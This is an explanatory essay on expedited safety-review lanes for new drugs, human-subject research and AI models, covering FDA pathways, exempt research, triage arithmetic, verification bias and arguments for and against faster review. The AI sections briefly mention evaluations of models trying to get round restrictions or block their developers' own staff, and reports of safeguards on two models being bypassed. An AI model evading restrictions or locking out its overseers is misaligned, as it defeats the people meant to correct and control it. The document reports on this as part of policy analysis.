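# What goes wrong when safety review offers an expedited lane

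## What an expedited lane is and how cases are sorted into it

Safety review is the examination of a new drug, a study on human volunteers or an advanced AI model before it reaches the people it might harm. Most review systems offer an expedited lane alongside full review. Full review is the standard route, with all the evidence and scrutiny the system normally requires, and an expedited lane is any route that requires less evidence, less scrutiny or less time. Triage is the sorting of cases between the two. Entry criteria are the written tests a case must pass to use the expedited lane, and a miss is a hazardous case that gets into that lane.

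Triage happens before review, so whoever sorts the cases has to rely on a form, a product description or a quick test. Full review is needed because these don't always reveal a hazard.

### The standard route for drugs, research and AI models

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Drug Approval Process* describes the steps, which begin with toxicity tests in several animal species. The company then applies to test the drug on people, and the agency checks that the planned trials do not put volunteers at unreasonable risk. Phase 1 trials typically involve 20 to 80 healthy volunteers and identify the most frequent side effects. Phase 2 trials involve hundreds of patients and provide the first data on whether the drug works, usually by comparing it with a placebo or another drug. Phase 3 trials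 involve thousands of patients, across different populations and doses. The company then submits all the animal and human data to the FDA in a new drug application. The agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is fit to review. If it is, a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists reviews the evidence, inspectors visit the factory, and the reviewers either approve the drug or send the company a response letter. Because trials cannot predict all of a drug's effects, monitoring continues after approval. The company must send the agency periodic safety updates, and doctors and patients can report harms through a voluntary system called MedWatch.

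Research on people that the US government funds or conducts goes before an institutional review board (IRB), a committee at the research institution. The federal regulations, known as the Common Rule, require at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The researchers submit their plan and the consent form. The members consider whether the study keeps risks as low as it reasonably can, whether its potential benefits justify the remaining risks, whether the choice of subjects is fair, and whether people will know what they are agreeing to. They can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it. Unlike the FDA's drug reviewers, who judge results, IRB members judge a plan, so they always have to estimate harm that has not yet had a chance to occur. For certain low-risk studies, one experienced member may review the plan on the board's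 behalf. The regulations call this "expedited review", which is confusing because there is an even lighter option for research in the exempt categories, which does not need ordinary IRB review at all.

AI developers do most of the safety review of their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives a fair idea of the work. The company generally tests several snapshots of a model during training and compares its abilities with thresholds fixed in advance. One threshold is whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Other tests covered hacking, misuse by customers, and the model's own conduct, such as attempts to get round restrictions. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran some. The methods range from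 automated question sets to uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. All of them depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, because a model that does badly on a half-hearted test may do much better for a determined user. Review can begin well before release. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that checks whether the model behaves as its makers intend and can block even the company's own staff from using it.

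Governments have a smaller and less settled part in this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) aligns its practices with two legal regimes, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its drafters aimed it at frontier models, those whose general capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models available. Before such a model goes on the market, the code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the developer to identify the large-scale risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions.

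In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later, it had still not published the document, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what the tests require. Washington had also asked American developers not to give the UK institute new models before release. It withdrew that request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

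### Four ways to lighten a review

Expedited lanes differ in what they take away from the standard review, and people confuse even those run by a single agency. The FDA has four programmes for speeding drugs to patients, and according to its *Fast Track, Breakthrough Therapy, Accelerated Approval, Priority Review*, their names invite confusion because each implies speed.

Accelerated approval reduces the evidence a company needs before it can sell a drug. According to the FDA's *Project Confirm*, the agency developed it in 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, and Congress wrote it into law in 1997 and again in 2012. Standard approval normally requires proof that patients benefit. Under accelerated approval, the company may instead rely on a surrogate endpoint, which is a laboratory value, scan or similar measure used in place of how patients feel, function or survive. By law, the surrogate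 must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". For cancer drugs, the usual surrogate is the response rate, which measures how many patients' tumours shrink or disappear, and for how long. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit. If the trial succeeds, the approval becomes an ordinary one. If it fails, the company may withdraw the drug, or the FDA may do so after a public hearing, though some drugs have stayed on sale after failed trials.

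Under priority review, the FDA aims to act on an application within 6 months, compared with 10 months under standard review. The FDA's *Priority Review* states that the designation does not change the length of clinical trials, the standard for approval, or the quality of evidence necessary. Reviewers therefore have four fewer months to read the same dossier, though the agency intends to give priority applications more of its attention.

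Exempt research gets less scrutiny, and sometimes hardly any. The exempt categories describe kinds of study, and a study that fits one of them needs no ordinary IRB review. HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains in its *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* that the regulations do not specify who must decide whether a study fits, and do not require anyone other than the researcher to be involved. The department recommends against leaving the decision to researchers alone, because they have an interest in the answer. But it also describes an arrangement it could accept, in which the researcher answers a yes-or-no checklist, files it with the institution and starts the study at once, without anyone reading the form first. The checklist alone then sorts the cases, so correct sorting depends on whether its questions lead to correct answers.

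The last kind of relief is for cases that resemble one already accepted. Makers of many medical devices in the United States can gain clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market, often without new clinical trials. Similarly, the EU code lets a developer compare a new model with an accepted one, called a safe reference model. If the comparison shows that the new model is similarly safe, it needs no independent outside evaluators. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the simplest case, in which a developer trains a large, a medium and a small model together, demonstrates that the large one is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the other two. Anthropic's own rules have a similar provision, which lets the company skip some of its most laborious tests for a model that does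 not advance the frontier.

These lanes also select cases on different grounds, so their mistakes have different consequences. Accelerated approval is for drugs that treat serious diseases and meet a need that existing treatments do not, while priority review is for drugs that promise a significant improvement. Both are meant to be fast because patients are waiting, and neither set of criteria implies that the drug is safer than others. The exempt categories and the resemblance rules rest instead on a prediction that the case is low in hazard. A mistaken accelerated approval typically puts a drug on sale that does not help, but a confirmatory trial is still due to check whether it works. If a prediction of low hazard is wrong, a dangerous case passes with little examination, and often no later test is due.

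### A worked example

Suppose that a review body uses a predictive screen to sort 1,000 submissions, 50 of them hazardous, and sends about 600 to the expedited lane. Suppose also, generously, that full review recognises every hazard it receives. If the entry criteria correctly flag 90 percent of hazards, 45 of the 50 go to full review and 5 enter the expedited lane. About one case in 120 in that lane is hazardous, compared with one in 20 among all submissions. The body avoids about 600 full reviews and misses 5 hazards, which many people would consider a good trade-off.

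Now suppose 10 of the 50 hazards are of a kind the criteria do not mention, perhaps because the technique is new or the drafters never thought of it. The criteria give the sorter no reason to stop these cases, so about 60 percent of them, or 6, go to the expedited lane, the same share as for ordinary cases. The criteria still catch 90 percent of the other 40 hazards and miss 4, so 10 hazards in total enter the expedited lane.

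| Kind of submission | Number | To full review | To expedited lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard the criteria mention | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Hazard the criteria do not mention | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Harmless | 950 | about 355 | about 595 |

The misses have doubled, although the criteria work exactly as well as before on everything they mention. The unmentioned kind makes up a fifth of the hazards and three fifths of the misses. In general, if *H* is the number of hazards, *u* the share of them that the criteria do not mention, *s* the share of mentioned hazards that the criteria catch, and *p* the share of ordinary cases that go to the expedited lane, then

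misses = *H* × [(1 − *u*)(1 − *s*) + *u* × *p*]

With the figures above, this is 50 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 10. Catching every listed hazard (*s* = 1) would remove the 4 misses in the first term but leave the 6 in the second. Widening the lane to take 80 percent of ordinary cases would raise those 6 to 8, even if the sorter remained just as good at spotting known dangers.

The weakest assumption is that unmentioned hazards are sorted like ordinary cases. A cautious official who sends anything unfamiliar to full review would miss fewer of them than the example assumes. A new hazard inside a very routine-looking submission would be more likely to be missed, because the lane exists to take such submissions. The example also counts all misses equally, though some may be trivial and others disastrous.

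### Why the misses stay out of sight

The review body probably wouldn't notice from its own files that its misses had doubled. Its reviewers would find 40 hazards in the full-review pile instead of the 45 they might have found, and a drop that small could pass for chance or even good news. The other 10 would be in the expedited lane, where nobody examines cases closely.

Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when the people who get the definitive test are mainly those flagged by a first, cheaper test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented case. A clinic scans 500 patients for cancer, and 100 scans look abnormal. Biopsies of 75 of those 100 patients find disease in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds disease in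 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 percent. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so that whole group probably has about 50 cancers. The same adjustment brings the abnormal group to about 67. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 percent.

Something similar happens in prostate cancer screening. Doctors have generally offered a biopsy only to men whose blood level of the protein PSA is above a cut-off, so cancers in men below it go uncounted. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* reports that in one trial that biopsied men below 3 nanograms per millilitre, 17 percent of them had prostate cancer. Many of those tumours might never have caused trouble, but the usual procedure would have recorded the men as clear.

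If no one rechecks a cleared case, a miss is counted only when harm appears. Breast screening programmes keep such a count deliberately. An interval cancer is one found through symptoms after a clear screening test and before the next invitation, and *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes* ranks the rate of these cancers among the most important early indicators of how well a programme works. The measure is useful but late, because by then the woman has lost the benefit of early detection. Screening programmes know whom they screened and what a missed cancer looks like, but a review body may have neither advantage. If a drug on the market does not improve survival, the patients who die on it look much like patients who would have died anyway, so doctors have no obvious event to report.

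The direct remedy is to give full review to some cases that did not seem to need it. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* recommends the medical version, in which a random sample of participants gets the definitive test whatever the first test showed. But misses are rare, so a small sample gives an unreliable estimate of how many there are. Suppose auditors fully review a random 60 of the 600 cases in the expedited lane, 10 of which are misses. On average they will find one hazard, but about a third of the time they will find none. If they scale up from what they find, no hazards implies that triage caught everything, one implies that it caught 80 percent (the true figure), and two imply 67 percent. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in simulated studies of 5,000 people. When about a tenth of the participants had the definitive test, corrected scores for the same screening test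 ranged from 0.55, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.85, which is good; the true score was 0.75. An audit of 300 cases would almost always find at least one hazard, but it would also use up half the labour that the lane was meant to save.

### Where the views part

Defenders and critics of expedited lanes could both accept this arithmetic. They disagree about the facts that go into it:

- how much harm full review does by keeping useful things waiting;
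- whether written entry criteria can recognise a hazard that their drafters did not have in mind;
- whether resemblance to an accepted product is good evidence that a new one is safe;
- whether companies carry out the checks they promise for after approval, and whether regulators act on the results;
- whether a shorter clock, with the evidence unchanged, lets more hazards through;
- whether a lane that starts narrow stays narrow.

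## The case for expedited lanes

Defenders of expedited lanes argue first that full review harms people by making them wait. A gatekeeper can err by approving something harmful, which statisticians call a Type I error, or by holding back something that would have helped, a Type II error. A longer review normally lets fewer harmful products through, but it also delays good products for everyone who could have used them. Defenders conclude that a gatekeeper that ignores the harm from delay will review too much.

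### Why the victims of delay are hard to see

In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, the economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok explain why officials fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a good one. If a new drug makes a child gravely ill, television crews film him in hospital and Congress may hold hearings. If a child dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctor probably never learn that the drug existed. The manufacturer knows, but drug companies hesitate to antagonise the FDA by complaining, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) uses Tabarrok's phrase for these unnoticed deaths, an "invisible graveyard".

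Klein and Tabarrok quote Henry Miller, a physician who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, while the average review at the time took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

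Tabarrok adds that a wrong refusal usually stands because hardly anyone tests a refused drug again, whereas doctors go on using and studying an approved drug, so its bad effects tend to come out. This is a good argument where the harm is conspicuous, as when the 1976 swine flu vaccine temporarily paralysed a small number of people. It is much weaker for a cancer drug that simply doesn't work, because doctors can easily overlook that kind of failure.

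In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of a 1962 US law that required companies to prove a drug effective before selling it. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) summarises his findings that the law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16, and that the American total fell by 54 percent relative to the British one. Because the law was meant to keep out ineffective drugs, Peltzman used sales to check whether it had done so. Doctors and patients should gradually abandon a drug that does not work, so if the law had weeded out such drugs, those approved after 1962 should have kept their sales better than earlier ones. They did not, and he concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions. His estimate depends on doctors and patients being able to learn from experience whether a drug works, which is easier with a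 painkiller than with a drug meant to add two months of life.

The right balance between the errors also varies with the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the trial design with the lowest expected cost. In simplified form, if *q* is the chance that a drug works, *α* the chance that a useless drug passes its trial, *β* the chance that a useful one fails, and *A* and *B* the costs of those two mistakes, then

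expected cost = (1 − *q*) × *α* × *A* + *q* × *β* × *B*

For a trial of a given size, lowering *α*, the chance of passing a useless drug, raises *β*, the chance of failing a useful one. If a trial with the usual 2.5 percent threshold for *α* fails a useful drug one time in five, loosening the threshold to 25 percent would cut those failures to fewer than one in fifty. If half of all candidate drugs work, the looser threshold does less harm overall whenever withholding a useful drug is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as approving a useless one.

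Isakov and colleagues estimated the harms from data on how much death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which they treat as a terminal illness with no existing therapy, the best threshold was 23.9 to 27.8 percent, roughly ten times the standard. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, which makes the standard slightly too lax. These results support a lane for desperate patients rather than looser rules for everyone. They assume that a useless drug does little harm to a dying patient, which is false if the drug is very toxic or keeps the patient from something better.

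### How AIDS patients won a faster route

People with AIDS made the harm of delay visible because they were organised and dying quickly. The FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, on March 19, 1987, according to its *HIV/AIDS Historical Time Line 1981-1990*. Other drugs were in testing, but patients outside the trials had little chance of getting them. Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute, recalls in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career* that the agency took several years to approve a treatment. He thought the system had worked well for other diseases but was ill-suited to HIV, "and the activists knew it".

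On October 11, 1988, protesters gathered at FDA headquarters in Maryland. The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* put their number at 1,000 and reported that they shut the agency down for the day; the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts it at about 1,500. ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, wanted faster research, faster approval and a say in both. The government was already loosening its rules. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* describes new rules in 1987 that let patients obtain experimental drugs outside trials, and a 1988 initiative that sped up approval for some drugs against conditions such as AIDS. The "parallel track" followed, supplying unapproved drugs to people with AIDS who could not join a trial and had no satisfactory alternative. About 12,000 people received the drug stavudine this way before its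 approval in 1994, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval*. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits the activists with speeding up approval by two or more years.

The permanent change came in December 1992, when the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992) allowed approval on a surrogate endpoint. Critics told the agency that the rule would fill the market with ineffective drugs. The FDA replied that it would not, provided companies complied with every part of the programme, because the rule covered only serious illnesses and required evidence to support the surrogate. The case for accelerated approval still depends on the surrogate predicting real benefit and the company doing the follow-up study.

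Expedited lanes have had their best result with HIV. Thirty HIV treatments came through accelerated approval. *A framework for assessing the impact of accelerated approval* (2022) reports that the surrogates used for HIV proved highly predictive, and that the FDA eventually accepted them for ordinary approvals too. With these drugs, and with later improvements in how doctors use them, people with HIV now live almost as long as people without it.

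It is harder to say how much of it came from speed. Mark Harrington (1996), an AIDS activist who had campaigned for early access, later described two drugs with quite different results. The FDA approved ddI in 1991 based on a small rise in patients' CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. A year later the same trial confirmed a modest benefit, so ddI had probably helped at least some of the 16,000 people who had taken it outside the trials. Roche's ddC was the first drug to come through the 1992 lane. In the only solid clinical study, twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. The FDA approved ddC for use with AZT because small studies suggested that the combination might work better, but a larger trial in 1993 failed to confirm this. Harrington wrote that Roche never did its promised follow-up studies, although *A framework for assessing the impact of accelerated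 approval* counts all 30 HIV treatments as having met their obligations.

The most impressive early result came from outside the expedited lane. Harrington and his allies pressed Abbott to measure deaths in its trial of ritonavir, one of a new class of HIV drugs called protease inhibitors. In February 1996 the company announced that adding ritonavir to older treatments had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS, and the FDA gave it full approval almost at once. A few weeks later Merck's indinavir, another protease inhibitor, got accelerated approval based on surrogate data. Advanced AIDS killed so quickly that a large trial could prove a survival benefit in months, so using a surrogate saved less time than one might expect. A surrogate can save years in a slower disease, but it also takes years to find out if the surrogate is wrong.

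Some patients seek treatment elsewhere while a trial runs. Before ddC's approval, thousands of people bought it from underground suppliers. The FDA tested the pills and found that they contained anywhere from no ddC to ten times the recommended dose, enough to risk permanent nerve damage. Mulligan makes the same point about the Covid-19 vaccines of 2020, whose accelerated approval he credits with unprecedented net benefits. Before the vaccines were approved, people turned to potentially unsafe and ineffective remedies over which the FDA had no authority. An estimate that compares fast approval with people doing nothing therefore understates the harm of delay, at least where such substitutes are easy to get.

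### What faster drug reviews were worth

The best-known attempt to measure both errors on one scale concerns the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, which Congress first passed in 1992. Under these acts, drug companies pay the FDA a fee with each application, and in return the agency commits to review deadlines. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) combined US sales figures for drugs with the time the FDA had taken to review each one and the date of any withdrawal. They used the sales figures to estimate the surplus that a drug generates while on the market (the companies' profits plus the value to patients beyond the price), which starts sooner when review is faster.

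They found that the acts were worth $7 to $11 billion to producers and $7 to $20 billion to consumers, depending on how much power companies had over prices while their patents lasted. They calculated that the total of $14 to $31 billion was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They then estimated the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the first two acts and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even assuming that the acts were to blame for every withdrawal and that the drugs had helped nobody, they put the loss at about 56,000 life-years, which they called an extreme upper bound.

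The ratio is less decisive than it looks, because the life-years saved are converted from dollars, not counted directly. Dividing one set of figures by the other shows a rate of $100,000 per life-year, and the dollars include company profits. At that rate, consumers' gains alone would come to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is still more than the loss, though not by much at the low end.

A bigger problem is that Philipson and colleagues counted harms from reports that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA, and most adverse events are never reported. For the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks, they counted 1,349 deaths. Estimates from patients' medical records run to at least 38,000. At the 16 years of life lost per death that Philipson and colleagues used, 38,000 deaths from Vioxx alone would outweigh everything the acts gained. It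 is unclear whether a slower FDA would have refused the drug, and evidence on whether deadlines cause such mistakes has to come from elsewhere. Philipson and colleagues' estimate does show that getting good drugs to patients sooner has a large value, but it does not give a reliable upper limit on the harm from faster review.

### Reviewers who read everything

Another argument for lanes would hold even if delay did no harm. Reviewers have a fixed number of hours, and a board that must read every submission reads none of them closely. Defenders of lanes would therefore reject the assumption, made in the worked example of 1,000 submissions, that full review catches every hazard sent to it, and they would be partly right.

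Suppose instead that reviewers who spread their time over all 1,000 cases catch 70 percent of the 50 hazards, or 35. If 600 cases leave by the expedited lane, each of the other 400 gets two and a half times the attention. In the less favourable version of the example, 10 hazards leave with the 600. If the extra attention raises the catch rate to 90 percent, the reviewers find 36 of the remaining 40, one more than before, and most applicants have been spared a long wait. In general, if the entry criteria miss a share *m* of all hazards, the lane improves safety when

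catch rate with the lane ÷ catch rate without it > 1 ÷ (1 − *m*)

If the expedited lane misses a fifth of all hazards, reviewers' catch rate on the rest has to rise by a quarter to make up for it. That is impossible if they were already finding more than 80 percent of hazards. The gain from extra attention also disappears if managers respond to the lighter load by cutting staff.

Critics of IRBs have long made similar arguments. The historian Zachary Schrag contends in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that US regulators extended rules designed for medical experiments to interviews and surveys without good evidence that such work needed them. Erica Heath, a retired IRB director, told the journalist Melinda Young that the people who wanted social research left unregulated lost the argument and got the exempt categories as a compromise. Many institutions still impose more review than the rules require.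 Adrienne Bonilla, a research compliance officer at the University at Albany, where 99 percent of studies are social, behavioural or educational, told Young that "just adding another piece of paper or some bureaucratic requirement doesn't protect people."

That is plausible for most questionnaires. Bonilla says the risks her university deals with are mainly emotional harm and loss of privacy, and a committee may do little to prevent either by reading a consent form. But the critics' argument holds only if harm in this kind of research is rare and mild, and if a short form can identify the exceptions, such as a survey whose leaked answers could get someone fired.

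### Delay in the review of AI models

Scarce attention is a pressing problem in AI because developers change a model much more often than a drug company changes a molecule. Between major releases they retrain parts of it, adjust its safeguards and alter the software around it. They cannot repeat uplift trials and months of outside testing for each change. The government could not do this testing for them either, because the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has roughly 30 staff, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Some updates fix flaws, and requiring full review of every change would leave users with the flawed version for longer. The argument for an expedited lane holds if small changes to a model make only small changes to its hazards, and if someone can tell which changes are small before testing them.

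The sharpest recent complaint about delay came after the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to stop providing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person without a licence. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days.

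In a commentary on the episode, the Cato Institute objected that nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The government had published no standard, issued no written finding and offered no way to appeal, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato called the nominally voluntary system "a licensing system in disguise" and, in some respects, worse than the FDA, which at least has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks. It wants Congress to write clear rules that apply only to significant risks, which would in effect give most models a light route through review.

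Cato also warns that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The June order is poor evidence for that, since cooperation did not protect Anthropic. By Cato's own account, the company said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. The case for a published standard is stronger, but it assumes that officials can describe the significant risks before encountering them.

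Delay may also drive customers to less careful developers. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, argues that Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as capable, so each unpredictable American pause pushes businesses and governments towards them. As with underground ddC, people who cannot get the reviewed product use another. Rasser still favours a mandatory 30-day review before release. He argues that companies can plan for a scheduled review and run it alongside their own testing, whereas a sudden shutdown cuts off customers who already depend on the model. One such customer, Legion LegalTech, told a court that losing access was making its business less viable.

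His argument therefore supports predictable review more than light review. The competition argument justifies an expedited lane only if customers would leave over a delay of weeks and the rivals they choose are less safe. Rasser gives a credible motive for switching but doesn't say how many customers switched in June.

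## The case against expedited lanes, and the case for lanes with conditions

Some critics accept that delay kills people but still think expedited lanes do more harm than good. They argue that even a well-run lane fails, because having a lane changes how companies, patients and regulators behave. The worked example left out these changes because it used the same 1,000 submissions no matter how easy the lane was to enter.

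### Easier tests attract weaker candidates

A company deciding whether to test a doubtful drug is placing a bet. If the trial costs *C*, a useless drug has a chance *p* of getting through, and approval is worth *R*, then

expected profit = *p* × *R* − *C*

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, start with a $10 million trial that a useless drug passes 5 percent of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average, so it applies. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every good one, and a good one passes 80 percent of the time. Once the useless drugs are worth submitting, they make up 56 percent of approvals, although the test is as accurate as before.

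Bates and colleagues then apply the calculation to the FDA, assuming that late-stage trials cost $50 million. If approval requires two successful trials, a placebo gets through about once in 1,600 attempts. If one success out of two is enough, which is their loosest version of accelerated approval, a placebo gets through about once in 20.

| Value of approval | Placebo's expected profit, two successes needed | Placebo's expected profit, one success in two needed |
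|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | −$49 million | −$1 million |
| $10 billion | −$44 million | $444 million |
| $100 billion | $13 million | $4.9 billion |

A placebo becomes worth submitting when approval is worth more than *C* ÷ *p*, which is $80 billion under the strict rule and about $1 billion under the loose one. This is a problem for the threshold of about 25 percent that Isakov and colleagues recommended for pancreatic cancer drugs. Bates and colleagues object that the recommendation ignores how a looser threshold would change which drugs companies submit.

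The model has obvious weaknesses. Companies seldom know that a drug is useless, and its calculations leave out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay much for a drug with thin evidence. The loose rule is also more lenient than the FDA's usual practice. But the argument doesn't depend on companies being dishonest. Drug companies have many abandoned candidates with poor prospects, and an easier test makes more of them worth another try.

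A company can also use the lane as a fallback. In 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted against ordinary approval for the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, and in June 2021 the agency gave it accelerated approval instead. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond interviewed people from drug companies, insurers and patient groups for *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026). The interviewees named this kind of "salvage option" as a sign that a drug would turn out badly.

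A drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, is a harder case. The FDA refused to consider Stealth BioTherapeutics' first application and rejected a later one, but suggested using leg-muscle strength as a surrogate endpoint. Stealth reapplied on that basis in August 2025 and received accelerated approval in September. Its chief executive said the agency already had the muscle data, so the change of lane seems to have mattered more than any new evidence. But a large trial was never possible with so few patients, and the FDA itself proposed the measure.

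### Organised winners and scattered losers

People who gain from a quick approval generally know who they are. The company has a regulatory department, and the patients often have an association. Those who lose are future patients who will take a drug that doesn't work, and the taxpayers and insurance customers who will pay for it. Few of them learn they had a stake in the decision. Klein and Tabarrok said much the same about the victims of delay, so each side believes the other side's victims get all the attention.

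There is some evidence that drugs are reviewed faster when patients are better organised. In 2002 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that, after controlling for numerous clinical factors, FDA reviews were shorter when the richest group representing patients with a disease was wealthier, and when the media covered the disease more. Changes in which party ran Congress or the White House seemed to make no difference. He gave the example of asthma drugs, which took longer to approve than arthritis drugs although asthma killed more people (Harvard Gazette, 2002). People with arthritis tended to be older, richer and more politically active than people with asthma.

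Drug companies also fund many patient advocacy groups. The Transmitter's *Patient advocacy groups accept funding pharma* reports that at least 83 percent of the 104 largest in the United States take money from the drug, device or biotech industries. Matthew McCoy, one of the researchers, said, "The 'patient' voice is speaking with a pharma accent." The Intercept's *New Report Exposes Patient Advocacy Groups as a Big Pharma Scam* (2016) reports that of the 42 patient groups that discussed review procedures with the FDA, at least 39 had drug company funding and at least 15 had industry representatives on their boards.

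Critics often cite eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which destroys boys' muscles. Patients with the disease lack a protein called dystrophin, and the trials used the amount the drug restored as a surrogate for benefit. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, key FDA staff thought at least 10 percent of the normal level would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The trials showed less than 1 percent. InSight+'s *Strings attached to patient lobby groups* recounts how families gave emotional testimony to the FDA's advisory committee, which still voted narrowly against the drug. In September 2016, after a sustained campaign, the agency gave eteplirsen accelerated approval. The manufacturer, Sarepta, has a history of funding patient groups, according to MDedge's *Do Neurology Patient Advocacy Groups Wield Too Much Power*.

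Industry money does not show that the families were wrong to ask. People with a fatal disease would want new drugs whether or not a company paid their bus fare, and the AIDS activists put as much pressure on drug companies as on the FDA. Patients also bear most of the risk themselves. Davis makes a better objection in *The Political Economy of 'Innovative' Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*, arguing that the case for faster review relies on a narrow idea of patients' needs as quicker access. Patients also need to know whether the drug works.

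The argument about scattered losers is stronger for AI. Patients who take an unproven drug have at least chosen to take it, but if an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims may never have used the model or heard of it. The developer and its customers benefit from an early release, while the people who bear the worst of the risk haven't been asked whether they accept it.

### Evidence is harder to get after approval

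A company has to produce evidence to get approval, but once it has approval, that incentive is gone. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulation gets its force from combining compulsory testing with a veto. Companies run more tests than they otherwise would because the regulator won't let them sell the drug without the results. They also have a reason to behave well, since most of their future profit depends on drugs they have yet to submit.

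Without the veto, a regulator has to rely on penalties. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that rich technology firms often treat fines as a routine annual expense. In KFF Health News's *Patient Advocacy Groups Rake In Donations From Pharma*, the physician Vinay Prasad says that a company has less incentive to collect information about a drug once it is approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a check on the follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 31 percent of those commitments.

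Even a company willing to run a confirmatory trial may struggle to complete it. The USC Schaeffer Center (2025) points out that it is harder to recruit patients for a trial once they can get the drug outside it. Patients who can get the drug from a doctor have little reason to risk a placebo, and in a study that lasts years, many who do join will drop out. Folotyn, a drug for a rare lymphoma, received accelerated approval in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way. Doctors then made it part of standard care, which made enrolment even harder. The trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

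### Approvals are hard to reverse

By the time the evidence arrives, doctors and patients may already depend on the product. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed. When an FDA panel considered the result, five of its six practising obstetricians voted to keep the drug on sale and collect more data, according to a statement by its maker in RAPS's *Makena withdrawal*. A panel recommended withdrawal in October 2022, according to Axios's *Preterm birth drug saga reflects concerns with FDA's fast-track process* (2022). According to JD Supra's *Withdrawal of Drug Approval Highlights*, the FDA's final decision came on April 5, 2023, about 12 years after the approval.

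Families can be just as reluctant to give up a drug. Several patients died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for Duchenne, and the FDA told the company to stop shipping it. Parents and patients campaigned to get it back, and the agency relented for patients who could still walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues blame the protest on the FDA, which skipped its own withdrawal procedure and gave families no chance to comment. They may be right, but families might well have protested after a proper hearing too.

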